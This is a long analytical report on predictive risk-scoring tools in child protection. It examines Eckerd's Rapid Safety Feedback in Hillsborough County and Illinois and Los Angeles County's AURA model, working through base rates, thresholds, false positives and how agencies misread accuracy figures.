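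An agency may also be better served by a tool that predicts a different outcome from the one a vendor offers. In *Bridging the gap* (2019), researchers from the City University of New York and the University of North Carolina trained a model to predict which allegations investigators would not substantiate. They included protective factors (strengths that make harm less likely) as well as risks. Such a model might help an agency avoid needless intervention, though it would still be trained on investigators' decisions, including their mistakes.

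A good score can do harm when officials use it for the wrong purpose, as happened with CANS. Its designers meant it to help plan a child's care, but the state also used it to set foster parents' pay. When foster parents helped a child recover, the child's score fell, and their pay fell with it. Caseworkers responded by scoring children as more troubled than they were, and some children were then sent to therapy they did not need.

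The Administration for Children and Families called predictive models more accurate than manual tools but gave no figures in the key points of its brief. A figure alone would not have been enough, because people often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, as happened with a number from Los Angeles County.

Another mistake is to compare how often two vendors' flags are right when their tools predict different outcomes, because that figure depends partly on how common the outcome is. Suppose one tool predicts a repeat report, which 30 percent of families will have, and its flags are right 40 percent of the time. Another predicts a serious injury, which occurs in 1 percent of families, and its flags are right 15 percent of the time. A family flagged by the first tool is only 1.3 times as likely as the average family to have the outcome, while a family flagged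 by the second is 15 times as likely. Even so, 85 of every 100 flags from the second tool would be wrong, and the agency might reasonably reject both.

**Where should the threshold be?** The threshold determines how much work the agency takes on and which errors it accepts, though buyers may think it is a technical setting and leave it to the vendor. The hypothetical tool described earlier flags 250 of 1,000 families, including 70 of the 100 with the outcome. If the agency can investigate only 100 families properly, it could raise the threshold until the tool flags 100. The tool might then flag only 40 of the families with the outcome, while the number of wrong flags would fall from 180 to 60. Statistical expertise can't settle whether it is acceptable to miss 30 more families in order to spare 120 others an investigation.

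The Midwest agency had to use a referral threshold that its state had set badly. Staff used a checklist to screen foster children over ten for signs of sex trafficking risk, such as unexplained money or clothes. They had to refer a child to a specialist team if they found one serious sign or three lesser ones. Twelve of the 20 interviewees said the team lacked the resources to handle all the referrals. A referral also gave the child a new case manager, even if the child already trusted the old one.

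**Did the test use local cases?** According to APHSA's guidance, states use different definitions and standards of proof when they "confirm" child abuse, so a model that predicts confirmed abuse well in one state may be predicting something else in the next. An untrained buyer may overlook this and accept good results from another state, especially if the sample was large.

A local test can also overstate a tool's accuracy if it uses better data than staff will have when they use the tool. Suppose a model relies heavily on recent arrests, and the vendor tests it on old records that list every arrest under the date it happened. If the police send their data to the agency only every three months, the model will miss the newest arrests once it is in use and do worse than it did in the test.

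Buyers often think of a model as a finished product and do not budget for its upkeep. According to Teixeira and Boyas, agencies generally accepted that they needed to update a model with new data at least once a year. Sometimes adjusting the existing model is enough, but sometimes the agency has to pay for a new one.

The problem can take a long time to notice. If a model predicts removal within two years, nobody can fully check today's scores for two years. In the meantime, an analyst can watch the share of families the tool flags. If that share jumps from 25 to 35 percent in a month, the cause may be a change in the data rather than in the families.

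Even the final results can mislead, because staff may act on the scores. If staff give high-scoring families effective help, fewer of them will lose their children, and the model will seem to have overstated the risk. The model will seem more accurate than it is if staff treat a high score as a reason for removal.

### What degrees teach

Master's programs in social work and public administration usually include a course in research methods, and public administration students generally study some statistics. These courses help students read program evaluations, but a student can do well in them without ever choosing a threshold for a predictive model or checking an old model against new cases. At least 12 of the 20 people interviewed at the Midwest agency had a master's degree in social work.

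Educators disagree about what to add to social work training. *Algorithmic decision-making in social work practice and pedagogy* (2024) describes a tension between teaching students to use these systems and teaching them to question them. The argument for teaching technical skills is that agencies increasingly require social workers to use such systems. Someone who can't read an error table will also find it hard to challenge a vendor, however strong their objections.

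The argument for concentrating on critique is that technical training can narrow the questions people ask. Students might learn to improve a model's predictions of child removal without asking whether the agency should be predicting removal, or whether the families mainly need money. A Virginia Tech case study, *Albatross County Child Abuse Screening Tool* (2025), takes this approach, concentrating on ethical and systemic dilemmas such as whether a screening model reduces human bias or encodes it in a new form.

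The 2024 article recommends teaching both kinds of knowledge together, with examples from practice, and the five judgments support that view. Social workers are well placed to see that a removal is not the same as abuse, and that a bad threshold can separate a child from a trusted adult. But they need some arithmetic to work out how many families a threshold will affect. Assessing bias also takes both, because someone has to compare a model's errors across groups and then decide which differences are unfair.

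Educators have little research to guide them. A review by Gardiner and colleagues, listed in NCAC's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection & Child Welfare* (2026), found 53 relevant articles on AI in social work from 2014 to 2024. The review's subjects included the skills social workers need.

New degree courses will also be slow to reach the people who approve purchases. In the survey by Borah and colleagues, 34 percent of respondents had been in the field for more than 20 years, so most of them probably graduated before agencies used predictive risk models. Borah and colleagues recommend training in "AI literacy" at every stage of a career. That could help, but respondents mostly used AI for writing and paperwork, and a course designed for those uses might teach a director to use a chatbot safely without covering risk models.

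### Does lack of training cause bad purchases?

Untrained buyers plausibly choose worse tools, but none of these studies shows it. Showing it would require comparing buyers who knew more with buyers who knew less, and measuring how well their purchases turned out. Teixeira and Boyas studied five agencies that all depended on outsiders, and could not yet measure the results for any of them. Even Allegheny County, which has its own analysts, hired an outside team.

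Agencies that hired for-profit companies saw less of how their models were made. They may have chosen those companies because they already knew too little to want more access, or they may have known little because the companies did the work out of sight. Interviews conducted after the purchase can't distinguish between these explanations.

State policy required the Midwest agency to use both CANS and the trafficking checklist, so it is an even weaker example of ignorance leading to a bad purchase. Its staff could describe exactly how the tools were failing but had no power to replace them. Training them in statistics would not have changed the state's rules. The officials who made those rules might have benefited from such training, but the researchers interviewed only the agency's staff.

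A lack of time or money can produce the same result as a lack of knowledge. An agency under pressure after a child's death may buy a tool before anyone can test it, even if its director knows it should be tested. An agency that can't afford analysts is also likely to have old data systems and few services to offer the families it flags, so if its model disappoints, lack of knowledge is only one of several possible reasons.

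An experiment could give a clearer answer. Researchers could offer a short course to a random selection of directors and procurement officers, then ask everyone, trained or not, to choose between fictional bids. One bid might claim 95 percent accuracy without saying what outcome the tool predicts, while another might report more modest results from a local validation. If the trained group chose the second bid more often, that would show that training improves choices between fictional bids. Researchers would still have to follow real purchases to find out whether training leads agencies to buy better tools.

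## What happened when states bought Rapid Safety Feedback?

Rapid Safety Feedback began as one Florida county's response to a series of child deaths, and within a few years agencies in several other states had signed up for it. Illinois dropped it in 2017. Yan and colleagues cited that decision as their main evidence against vendors, so it matters what the tool did there and why it failed.

### Nine deaths in Hillsborough County

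Between 2009 and 2011, nine children died of maltreatment in Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa. All were under three, and all but one were living at home with an open child protection case. Florida pays private organizations to run most of its child welfare system. In July 2012 the state replaced the nonprofit that ran child welfare services in the county with Eckerd, under a contract worth about $65 million a year.

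Bryan Lindert, Eckerd's senior quality director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the nonprofit's staff studied the nine deaths and then all of the county's open cases, about 1,500 families (Lindert 2016, *The Heroin Epidemic and Parental Substance Abuse*). They wanted to know what the families of the dead children had in common and where casework had failed. Many of these families had young parents, an unmarried partner in the home, or a history of domestic violence or drug use. Common problems in casework included poor safety plans and too few useful home visits.

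The first version of the process needed very little technology. According to The Chronicle of Social Change, a news site covering child welfare, Eckerd selected about 175 cases a quarter based on the child's age. A reviewer then read each file to answer nine questions, such as whether the safety plan was strong enough for the risk of leaving the child at home and whether the case manager knew of any emerging dangers. If any answer was no, the reviewer called the case manager, and the two agreed on what to do. Eckerd checked off each step as the case manager completed it.

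Mindshare Technology, a Tampa software company, supplied the predictive model, which used Florida's past maltreatment records to estimate how likely a child was to suffer a life-threatening episode. Staff fed the model new county data every day. When it flagged a case, a reviewer read the file and, if something looked wrong, met the worker and supervisor the same day. Coaching continued until the risk factors were gone, the case closed or the child turned three. A new buyer could expect to pay about $200,000 to start and $90,000 a year after that.

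The model was meant only to select which files an experienced person would read. Lindert told Congress that Eckerd did not want machines making decisions.

### From nine deaths to none

Eckerd launched the process in January 2013. By December 2015 its reviewers had completed more than 2,000 reviews, and the nonprofit reported no abuse-related deaths among the children it served at home. A Los Angeles County commission that recommended the tool called this a "100 percent reduction in child fatalities" and said the process would work in a jurisdiction of any size.

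In March 2016, the Commission to Eliminate Child Abuse and Neglect Fatalities, appointed by Congress and President Obama, featured Hillsborough in a case study in its final report. Lindert attached the case study to the testimony. It credits the process with large improvements in casework, such as a 25 percent gain in the effectiveness of safety plans, but a footnote cites Eckerd's own website as the source. The commission states in another note that it did not endorse any specific product.

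The fall from nine deaths to none is stronger evidence the more deaths the county would have had anyway. If such deaths occur independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of a three-year period with none is as follows.

| Long-run average | Chance of no deaths in three years |
|---|---:|
| 3 a year | 0.01 percent |
| 2 a year | 0.2 percent |
| 1 a year | 5 percent |
| 1 every two years | 22 percent |

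The state stepped in at Hillsborough because its count of deaths was exceptionally high, and such counts tend to fall back whatever anyone does, a pattern that statisticians call regression to the mean. Lindert called the cluster of nine deaths in three years "unprecedented", and the commission noted that no other Florida county had seen so many in so short a time. One of Florida's 67 counties will always have the worst recent record. Luck is a very poor explanation for three years without a death if Hillsborough's normal rate was three a year, but such a run would not be remarkable if the usual rate was one a year or fewer.

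The timing is also uncertain. The case study gives death counts for 2009 to 2011 and from January 2013, but none for 2012. If the deaths had already stopped in 2012, the process could not have been the reason.

Even a real improvement would be hard to attribute to the model, because Hillsborough also got a new lead agency, a review of every open case and a coaching system at about the same time. Any of these changes might have saved lives without a risk score.

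The total also depends on which deaths are counted. The commission's case study mentions four infant deaths in the county in 2015 but leaves them out of its total. Two happened during investigations, which were the sheriff's responsibility. The other two were related to unsafe sleep, and the sheriff's office did not attribute them to abuse or neglect. The Chicago Tribune later found that at least five children had died under Eckerd's supervision in 2015 and 2016. Eckerd answered that four of these deaths were natural or related to unsafe sleep. The fifth was an alleged murder by a foster mother, but the child had not been through a Rapid Safety Feedback review.

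These exclusions are reasonable if the claim is that no child in the reviewed group died of abuse, but they don't support the broader claim of a 100 percent reduction in child deaths, which is the one a worried agency director would remember.

### How Illinois got the tool

By the May 2016 testimony, Eckerd and Mindshare were preparing versions for Alaska, Connecticut, Illinois, Maine and Oklahoma. Among these states, reporters and official investigators have described only Illinois's experience in any detail.

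George Sheldon took over the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) in February 2015, according to the Illinois Legislative Audit Commission. The department had been through a series of child deaths, and Sheldon made Rapid Safety Feedback central to his reform plans. He already knew its suppliers, Eckerd and Mindshare. Sunshine State News' *Illinois Dumps George Sheldon's 'Failed' Predictive Analytics Program* (2017), which draws heavily on the Tribune's reporting, reports that he had worked closely with Eckerd when he ran Florida's child welfare agency. Mindshare's website carried his endorsement. Soon after arriving in Illinois, he gave a senior job to Eckerd's chief external relations officer, who did not supervise the Eckerd contract and returned to Eckerd a year later.

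The department chose Eckerd without a competition. Jackson and Marx (2017), the Tribune reporters who first reported the cancellation, put the program's cost at $366,000. Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes an earlier Tribune article that put it at $375,000. Eckerd described its Hillsborough results as "remarkable" in its contract papers.

The department recorded the deal as a grant. In July 2017 the inspector general for state agencies and the inspector general for DCFS jointly concluded that this was mismanagement. Calling the deal a grant had let the department avoid the state's bidding rules, so nobody could tell whether an Illinois company would have done the work for less. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2018) says the department labeled several contracts as grants in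 an apparent attempt to escape scrutiny. The inspectors also found a conflict of interest, but it involved a different Florida contractor, which employed a man who owned property with Sheldon.

Sheldon said it was smart to bring in Florida experts he trusted, and that Eckerd and Mindshare had a good national reputation, which they did, partly because of the commission's report. He had run a state child welfare agency and had been acting head of the federal Administration for Children and Families, so he is a poor example of an ignorant administrator deferring to a vendor. His experience may have made him less likely to ask for proof, since he was buying from people he already knew.

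### What the alerts did

Eckerd and Mindshare gave a score from 1 to 100 to each child who was the subject of an abuse allegation to the Illinois hotline. The department publicly described the score as the child's risk of being killed or severely injured in the next two years. More than 4,100 children scored 90 or above. According to the department's records, 369 children, all under nine, had a 100 percent chance of death or serious injury.

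The warnings also reached private agencies that worked with "intact families", whose children remain at home while a caseworker visits. DCFS inspector general Denise Kane wrote that 20 to 30 percent of the intact family cases sent to these agencies carried a 90 percent "probability" of death or serious injury. Child Welfare Monitor's *Inspector General*, a blog post about the following year's report, puts the share at 25 to 50 percent.

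The agencies could do little with this information. Their contracts did not allow them to decline cases, and after the first month the department required only one visit a month to each family. Caseworkers were supposed to have no more than ten families, but some agencies averaged as many as 18 per caseworker. The department offered no extra money or lighter caseloads for the families with the worst scores, and it did not automatically ask a court to step in. Kane called this "unconscionable" and thought the ratings should have made officials ask whether the children were safe at home, even if the numbers were not statistically significant.

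A caseworker with 18 families might be warned that in five of them a child will almost certainly be killed or badly hurt. The caseworker can't visit all five every day and can't tell whether the warnings are true. Ignoring them may seem reckless, but trying to have the children removed could separate five families because of a misunderstood number.

In Hillsborough, the scores went to a trained reviewer rather than directly to caseworkers. Eckerd Connects, as the nonprofit was called by 2017, told the Tribune after its story that it recommends leaving the scores to experienced professionals trained on its model, not front-line caseworkers. Route Fifty likewise reported that the alerts should have gone to supervisors. Illinois therefore did not give the whole process a fair trial. Still, a vendor that knows its scores can mislead untrained staff has good reason to make sure those staff never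 see the scores.

### Why a score of 90 was not a 90 percent chance

If the scores had been true probabilities, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or been severely injured within two years. In the year to June 2017, Kane's office counted 108 deaths from all causes among children whose families had recently been involved with the department. Nearly all of the predicted harm would therefore have had to be severe injuries, and nobody reported injuries on that scale. Neither Eckerd nor the department appears to have published how many of the 4,100 children were later harmed.

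Eckerd rejected the literal reading. It said a score showed how closely a child's case matched those of children who had died or been severely maltreated, "not that it will result in" such an outcome. It admitted that the wording on the department's portal was confusing and said it had corrected this as soon as it found out. It also said the 4,100 cases were less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 it had analyzed over two years, and the 369 were less than a quarter of one percent.

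The percentages are correct, but they don't show that the tool was accurate. A program that picked 4,100 children at random would also flag less than 3 percent. To judge the tool, the department needed to know what share of the flagged children came to serious harm (its precision) and what share of the seriously harmed children it had flagged (its sensitivity).

Eckerd's explanation makes sense if the scores were meant only for ranking. Suppose that 1,500 of the 150,000 children, or 1 percent, were later killed or severely injured, and that 410 of them were among the 4,100 with the highest scores. One in ten flagged children would have come to serious harm, ten times the average rate. A reviewer with time to read only a few thousand files would do well to start with those. But the calibration would be terrible, because children with a stated risk of at least 90 percent would have an actual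 risk of 10 percent.

Now suppose that only 41 of the flagged children, or 1 percent, were harmed. That is the same rate as for children in general, so the ranking would be worthless as well. The figures that Eckerd and the Tribune published are consistent with either case.

Staff also could not interpret the score as a simple rank. Each of Allegheny County's 20 scores covers five percent of the records used to set them. If Eckerd's scores had worked the same way, about 10 percent of children would have scored above 90, but fewer than 3 percent scored 90 or more. Because the scale ran from 1 to 100 and the description mentioned death within two years, people could easily read the score as a percentage.

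Correcting the numbers would have been fairly simple with reliable records of past outcomes. An analyst could have run the model on children reported at least two years earlier, grouped them by score and counted how many in each group had since been killed or severely injured. If the count was 10 in 100 for scores of 90 and above, the screen could have shown "10 in 100" without changing the order of the cases. Doing this before the first alert would have been a local validation, and it might have shown Illinois whether the ranking was worth buying.

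### The deaths it did not flag

The model also ranked some children too low, which better wording could not have fixed. In April 2017, searchers found 17-month-old Semaj Crosby dead under a couch in her home in Joliet Township. The department had investigated the household at least ten times, and a caseworker had visited the day before Semaj went missing, but the model had not given Semaj a high score. A month later, 22-month-old Itachi Boyle died in Rock Island after eight investigations. The Tribune reported that the model had given little warning of such deaths.

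The model probably missed a child after ten investigations because the state's records were fragmented and incomplete. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes the Crosby household, where relatives and other adults came and went, some with children of their own. Many of the investigations were not linked in the department's computer system, and they did not cover everyone living there. A model using those records could have treated one very troubled home as several less troubled ones.

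The Associated Press (2017), summarizing the Tribune's findings, reported that the program failed to connect many children's investigations with those of their siblings or other adults in the home. There were also data entry errors, and state rules required the department to erase reports that investigators had judged unfounded. A model that relies on a family's history will underestimate the risk if much of that history is missing.

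Eckerd blamed the state's data and said accurate information would have produced different results. That may be true, but the model was supposed to work with the records Illinois had. Lindert had told Congress that daily access to a state's child welfare database was essential to the process. Eckerd and the state agency share responsibility for the failure, because a supplier that depends so heavily on a database should check the quality of the data before sending alerts, and so should the agency paying for the tool.

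We can't calculate the tool's overall sensitivity from two missed deaths. Even a model that caught 70 percent of such cases would miss three in every ten. News coverage of missed deaths also leaves out children who stayed safe because a reviewer noticed a high score. A fair test would count every death and severe injury among the 150,000 cases.

### What Illinois kept

Sheldon resigned in mid-2017. That December his successor, Beverly Walker, announced that she would not continue the contract because the tool "didn't seem to be predicting much". She published no test of its accuracy. The tool had given no warning before two high-profile deaths, and it had produced thousands of warnings that her staff could not use. Those were sensible reasons to stop the program, but they did not show how well it ranked cases.

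The department planned to improve how it linked investigations. It also considered asking lawmakers to let it keep records of past allegations that it had not proved. Keeping these records would give any future model more data, but a neighbor's malicious report could then count against a parent for years.

Walker kept Eckerd's training in case analysis, which she praised. Fifteen employees and three supervisors were using it to review about 2,700 intact family cases and find those at highest risk. In effect, Illinois dropped the algorithm and went back to something like the first Hillsborough version, in which trained people read files.

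### The other states and the 2022 evaluation

Other states kept using the tool after the cancellation. In December 2017 Eckerd said that agencies in Connecticut, Indiana, Louisiana, Maine, Ohio, Oklahoma and Tennessee were using variants of it. Alaska, one of the five early adopters named in 2016, was no longer on the list. The Chronicle of Social Change reported that Florida had adopted the process statewide.

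The supplier's list shows that the product was selling, but not that it worked. "Variants" could also mean quite different things, because Lindert had said that Eckerd would tailor the selection of cases and the review questions to each place. Oklahoma planned to use the process during investigations, whereas Hillsborough had begun with families whose cases were already open. There is little public information about how long each state kept the tool or why any of them stopped using it. At least one records request asked Illinois for studies of the tool's accuracy.

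The best evidence on whether the process protects children comes from a later study, *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (2022), in *Child Abuse & Neglect*. It evaluated a statewide version over several years, in a state that the abstract does not name. As in Oklahoma's plan, reviewers coached staff during investigations. The researchers looked at children whom the algorithm had rated as high risk and whose cases received the extra review, and compared them with children whose cases received the usual care. The outcome they measured was severe physical abuse, sexual abuse or neglect within 12 months of an earlier investigation.

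Rapid Safety Feedback did not reduce severe repeat maltreatment. The odds ratio was 1.05, where 1 would mean no difference and a lower number would mean that the process helped. If, for example, 5 in 100 high-risk children suffered severe maltreatment again under the usual care, the figure under Rapid Safety Feedback would be about 5.2 in 100.

The abstract gives neither the number of children nor a confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Without that range, readers cannot rule out a modest benefit or harm, even with an estimate so close to 1. The study was also quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers did not randomly assign children to the two groups. The comparison would make the process look worse than it was if the reviewed children were in greater danger to begin with, or if the extra scrutiny led staff to record maltreatment they would otherwise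 have missed.

The researchers also offered the possible explanation that the outcome was too remote from the intervention. Coaching during an investigation is meant to produce a thorough investigation and a good safety plan. A parent may relapse or a violent partner may move in months later, when the coaching may be long over. In Hillsborough, by contrast, reviewers could follow a case until the child turned three.

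This is a fair point, but it also weakens the case for buying the product. Eckerd had promoted the process on its record of preventing deaths, and in Illinois the scores covered the next two years. If better investigations don't lower the risk of severe harm even within one year, an agency that buys the process to save lives may be paying mainly for better documentation.

The result also does not show whether the model ranked children well. The coaching may have been ineffective, or the model may have picked the wrong children for it. To find out, researchers would need to test the model and the coaching separately, for example by giving the same coaching to some cases chosen by the model and others chosen by the simple age rule Eckerd started with.

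## Why did Los Angeles drop a model that caught most severe cases?

Neither Illinois nor its supplier published how many of the children flagged by Rapid Safety Feedback later came to serious harm. Los Angeles County had such figures for its own model, the Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment (AURA). In a test on old records, AURA flagged 76 percent of the severe cases, but about 96 percent of its flags were wrong. The county never used AURA on a live case and had dropped it by May 2017.

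### What SAS built

The county's Department of Children and Family Services began work on AURA as early as 2008, according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *How can big data help improve child maltreatment response and prevention?* The department later hired SAS, a large business software company, to build the model.

According to *Uncharted Waters*, from The Chronicle of Social Change, SAS started with the deaths, near-deaths and other critical incidents of 2011 and 2012. It searched the six months before each incident for reports of abuse, and used what it found to develop a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The data included earlier reports, contact with the police, mental health records and histories of drug and alcohol abuse. Marie Cohen, a former caseworker who supported the project, wrote in a Fostering Reform column, *No Risk in Trying New Approaches to Finding Children Most in Danger*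 (2016), that the strongest predictors included another report within the past six months, a parent's treatment for narcotics use, a younger child and earlier confirmed allegations.

SAS then scored the county's reports from 2013. A column on the Social Justice Solutions website confirms that the company had not used these reports to build the model, so this was a local validation. But SAS ran the test itself and stood to gain from a good result. KPCC's *Can an algorithm predict child abuse?* reported that the county had given SAS records without names and that only SAS staff knew the formula's details.

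SAS presented the results in October 2014 and concluded that AURA would have "enabled a significant reduction in the number of tragic outcomes" in 2013. A test on old records can't show that, because it doesn't measure how staff would have responded to the flags.

### How both figures can be true

SAS proposed flagging every report that scored 900 or more. In 2013 that would have produced about 4,000 flags, or 11 a day, and in 171 of those cases a severe incident followed within six months. The county's official review, *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (Nash, 2017), reports 3,829 false positives. That is exactly 4,000 minus 171, so the figure probably depends on a rounded total.

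The rest of the table can be calculated from two other published figures. If 171 incidents were 76 percent of the total, there were about 225 in all. If the 4,000 flagged reports were the top-scoring 10 percent, as Cohen wrote, SAS tested about 40,000 reports.

| | Severe incident within six months | No severe incident | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 171 | 3,829 | 4,000 |
| Not flagged | 54 | 35,946 | 36,000 |
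| Total | 225 | 39,775 | 40,000 |

The base rate was therefore about 0.56 percent, or one report in 178. A random selection of 4,000 reports would have included about 22 of the severe incidents. AURA identified 171, 7.6 times as many, and raised 22 false alarms for each severe incident it identified.

Even the best possible model would have looked bad by this standard if it had raised 4,000 flags. There were only 225 incidents to find, so at least 3,775 of the flags, or 94 percent, would have been wrong. For AURA, 96 percent were wrong, which is close to the minimum for that many flags.

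The figures, however, cover only families with at least one report before the current one, so the 76 percent is not a share of all the county's severe cases. In a separate analysis of 1,211 children who had died or suffered another severe incident, Nash found that 316, or 26 percent, had no earlier contact with the department.

### What people made of the numbers

The best-known criticism of AURA is that it had a "95 percent false positive rate". The phrase appears in *Los Angeles County quietly drops its first child welfare predictive analytics experiment* (2017), a blog post from the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), which campaigns against needless removals. The figure comes from Armand Montiel, the department's spokesman, who had correctly told The Chronicle of Social Change that no critical event followed about 95.6 percent of the flags. The false positive rate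 is the share of reports without a severe incident that were flagged, which was about 9.6 percent (3,829 of 39,775).

Descriptions of the 76 percent figure were also misleading. KPCC reported that AURA had accurately identified children in the highest range "76 percent of the time", which sounds as though about three in four of its flags were correct. KPCC also gave the cutoff as 800, not 900. In Reason's *Can Big Data Help Save Abused Kids?*, county official Genie Chough described the model as 76 percent accurate, which the article called significantly better than flipping a coin.

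The 76 percent figure was AURA's sensitivity. Its accuracy was about 90 percent, lower than the 99.4 percent a program would have scored by never flagging anyone. Reason also compared AURA's result with Allegheny County's "76 percent accuracy" in predicting foster care placement, but that number appears to be an AUC, which is neither sensitivity nor accuracy.

Both sides misdescribed the cases. Joshua New wrote in *Why Are Child Welfare Advocates Sabotaging Data-Driven Efforts to Protect Children?* (2016) that AURA would have flagged 76 percent of cases that ended in a child's death, but most of the incidents may not have been deaths. New also left out the false alarms. USC News' *Can we use big data to fight child abuse?* erred in the other direction by calling nearly 4,000 flagged cases "unfounded", which in child protection means that investigators found no basis for the allegation. A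 false positive in this test meant only that the child did not die or suffer another severe incident within six months.

A later test produced even less useful figures. An aide to the department's director told The Chronicle of Social Change that AURA had linked risk factors to abuse or neglect in early 2014 records at an "85 percent correlation rate", which is not a standard measure of performance. The director, Philip Browning, said that the tool had rated 11,000 of 36,000 cases as high risk. If both figures came from the same test and the 85 percent was the share of abuse or neglect cases that AURA flagged, the tool would have found only 2.8 times as many of them as picking 11,000 cases at random.

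### One flag a day or eleven

The county could have avoided 4,000 flags by choosing a different threshold. Fostering Reform also gives results for the top 1 percent and the top 20 percent of reports, which can be combined with the totals above to estimate the counts for each threshold.

| Reports flagged | Flags a year | Severe incidents found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
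| Top 1 percent | 400 | 128 | 32 percent |
| Top 10 percent | 4,000 | 171 | 4 percent |
| Top 20 percent | 8,000 | 187 | 2 percent |

Flagging the 1 percent of reports that SAS's model ranked highest, about one a day, would have found 57 percent of the incidents. Flagging the top 10 percent would have added 3,600 flags and found only 43 more incidents, or one for every 84 added flags. The next 4,000 flags would have found about 16, or one for every 250. The ranking still beat chance in that last group, because picking 4,000 of the remaining 36,000 reports at random would have found only about 6.

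Reports in the top 1 percent were 57 times as likely as the average report to precede a severe incident, which is remarkable and perhaps suspicious. A model can seem that good if its test data include information that staff entered after the incident, such as a note from the investigation into a child's injury. There is no public evidence that this happened with AURA, but an independent tester should have checked for it first.

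### The county's review

On September 20, 2016, the county's Board of Supervisors ordered a review of how the department assessed risk. Yonatan Aguilar, an 11-year-old boy who weighed 34 pounds, had died the month before, and his mother faced a murder charge. The county's existing checklist, Structured Decision Making, had rated the boy's risk as high four times between 2009 and 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. County supervisors call for study of child risk assessment tool* (2016). Social workers had overridden the checklist's recommendations to open a case.

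The supervisors asked for a report within 60 days on the checklist and its alternatives, including AURA. Michael Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, delivered it more than seven months later.

Nash raised two objections to AURA in a single paragraph. So many false positives could overwhelm the department and make it less effective, and SAS's proprietary "black box" did not show how the variables affected a score.

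The strength of the first objection depends on what staff would have had to do about each flag. The Chronicle of Social Change reported that the hotline took about 220,000 calls in 2014 and the department investigated 35 percent of them, which comes to about 210 investigations a day. An agency of that size could read 11 extra files a day, but sending a second investigator to 11 more homes might overwhelm it, since caseloads could exceed 30 children per worker. A higher threshold would have cut the number of flags, which Nash's paragraph doesn't mention.

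Secrecy can't fully explain the decision either, because Nash also called the existing checklist a "black box" and recommended keeping it. The review asked the checklist's developer to disclose enough of the formula for others to test it. The checklist had one advantage, a 2014 statewide validation study, but the developer had conducted that study itself and nobody had repeated it for Los Angeles alone.

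Chough, who called AURA "fatally flawed", described more serious problems to Reason. The county had tried to validate the model, but researchers could not replicate its performance. If so, the only support for the 76 percent figure was the seller's own claim. The data also could not be updated in real time, a serious weakness in a model that relied partly on reports from the past six months.

The review doesn't establish whether AURA was better than the checklist it might have replaced. Among children who died or had a critical incident between 2012 and 2016, the checklist had rated 61 percent (565 of 931) as high or very high risk, compared with 76 percent for AURA. But the review doesn't report how many families in total received high scores. The checklist did no better than chance if it rated 60 percent of all families that way, but nearly as well as AURA if it rated 10 percent that way.

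A better score might not have saved Yonatan. Department policy discouraged staff from opening a case unless they had substantiated the allegation, whatever the risk score. In Nash's sample of severe cases, staff had opened cases for 304 of 471 high-risk children with substantiated allegations but only 5 of 167 without them. Nash recommended retraining staff and changing the policy so that they could open a case or offer services on the basis of a high score, even without a substantiated allegation.

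Politics may also have contributed to the decision to drop AURA. The department had known about the false alarms since at least 2015, but it was still preparing an open tender in which SAS would compete with other companies. An aide to one supervisor told The Chronicle of Social Change that worries about civil liberties and profiling had slowed the project. Meanwhile, California had started work on a model that it promised to make transparent. NCCPR thought this was a likelier reason for the decision than the false alarms. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the timing better.

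### What should happen after a flag?

Supporters and critics of AURA largely disagreed about what the department would do with a high score. Cohen compared a high score to a genetic marker for cancer, which is a reason to monitor someone rather than a diagnosis. In The Chronicle of Social Change's *Supervisors Are Right to Push L.A. County on Replacing SDM*, Cohen suggested that a high score could lead to an extra review or a second worker on the case. The Imprint's *CNBC Covers Predictive Analytics in Child Abuse Prevention* pointed out that a low score could also lead an investigator to reconsider a hunch that a child was in danger, and so keep some families together.

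Cohen also objected to the term "false positives" because a child who is abused but not killed or severely injured still needs protection. That is true, but the published results don't show how many of the 3,829 flagged cases involved such abuse. A county that wants to find those children should choose a target outcome that includes them. Los Angeles later chose a more common outcome, foster care placement, for a university-built model whose flags call for extra supervision. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that these flags were right 56.9 percent of the time in testing.

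Richard Wexler, who runs NCCPR, doubted that the department would limit itself to offering extra help. NCCPR argued in *Data-nuking poor families is not the answer to child abuse* (2016) that few caseworkers would dare leave a child at home after a high score, because they would take the blame if the child died. It also said that AURA's risk factors, such as frequent emergency room visits and changes of school, were common among poor families whether or not they abused their children.

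Los Angeles's experience with its checklist offers some support for both sides. Caseworkers did dare to ignore high scores, including Yonatan's. But after his death, the supervisors' motion listed the "ability to override results" among the checklist's possible shortcomings. That fits Wexler's warning in *LA County Nixes Alarmingly Unreliable “Predictive Analytics” Foster Care Scheme* that any limits on using a score would disappear once a child rated as high risk died.

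Whether a flag is worth acting on depends on how often flags are right, how often the response prevents harm, and what the response costs. If extra attention would have prevented one in ten of the 171 incidents, the county would have had to respond to 4,000 flags to prevent about 17, or 234 flags for each one prevented.

If each response were a three-hour review of the file, the reviews would take 12,000 hours a year, or the work of six or seven full-time employees. That is about 700 hours for each death or severe injury prevented, which many people would consider well worth the time. Reviewing only the top 1 percent would reduce that to about 94 hours, if SAS's results were sound and the reviews worked equally well.

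Removing children because of a score would be indefensible, because the county would take 22 other children from their homes for each one it saved, even if every removal of an endangered child prevented a severe incident. Cohen agreed that agencies should not remove children based on a high score alone. Francesca LeRúe, head of the department's risk management division, told The Chronicle of Social Change that a score could justify directing more services to a family but not detaining a child.

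Between these extremes, the harm to a family is harder to judge. A file review that finds nothing barely affects the family, but an extra home visit can frighten children and make parents miss work. For Black and Indigenous families, involvement with the system can last for years, according to ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021).

A parent may not feel free to refuse voluntary services from an agency that can take their child. Miranda Sheffield, who had a baby while in foster care in Los Angeles, told The Chronicle of Social Change that county workers had threatened to allege neglect unless she agreed to leave care. The workers were trying to end her support rather than add to it, but her account shows how little choice a young mother may have when the agency asks for her consent.

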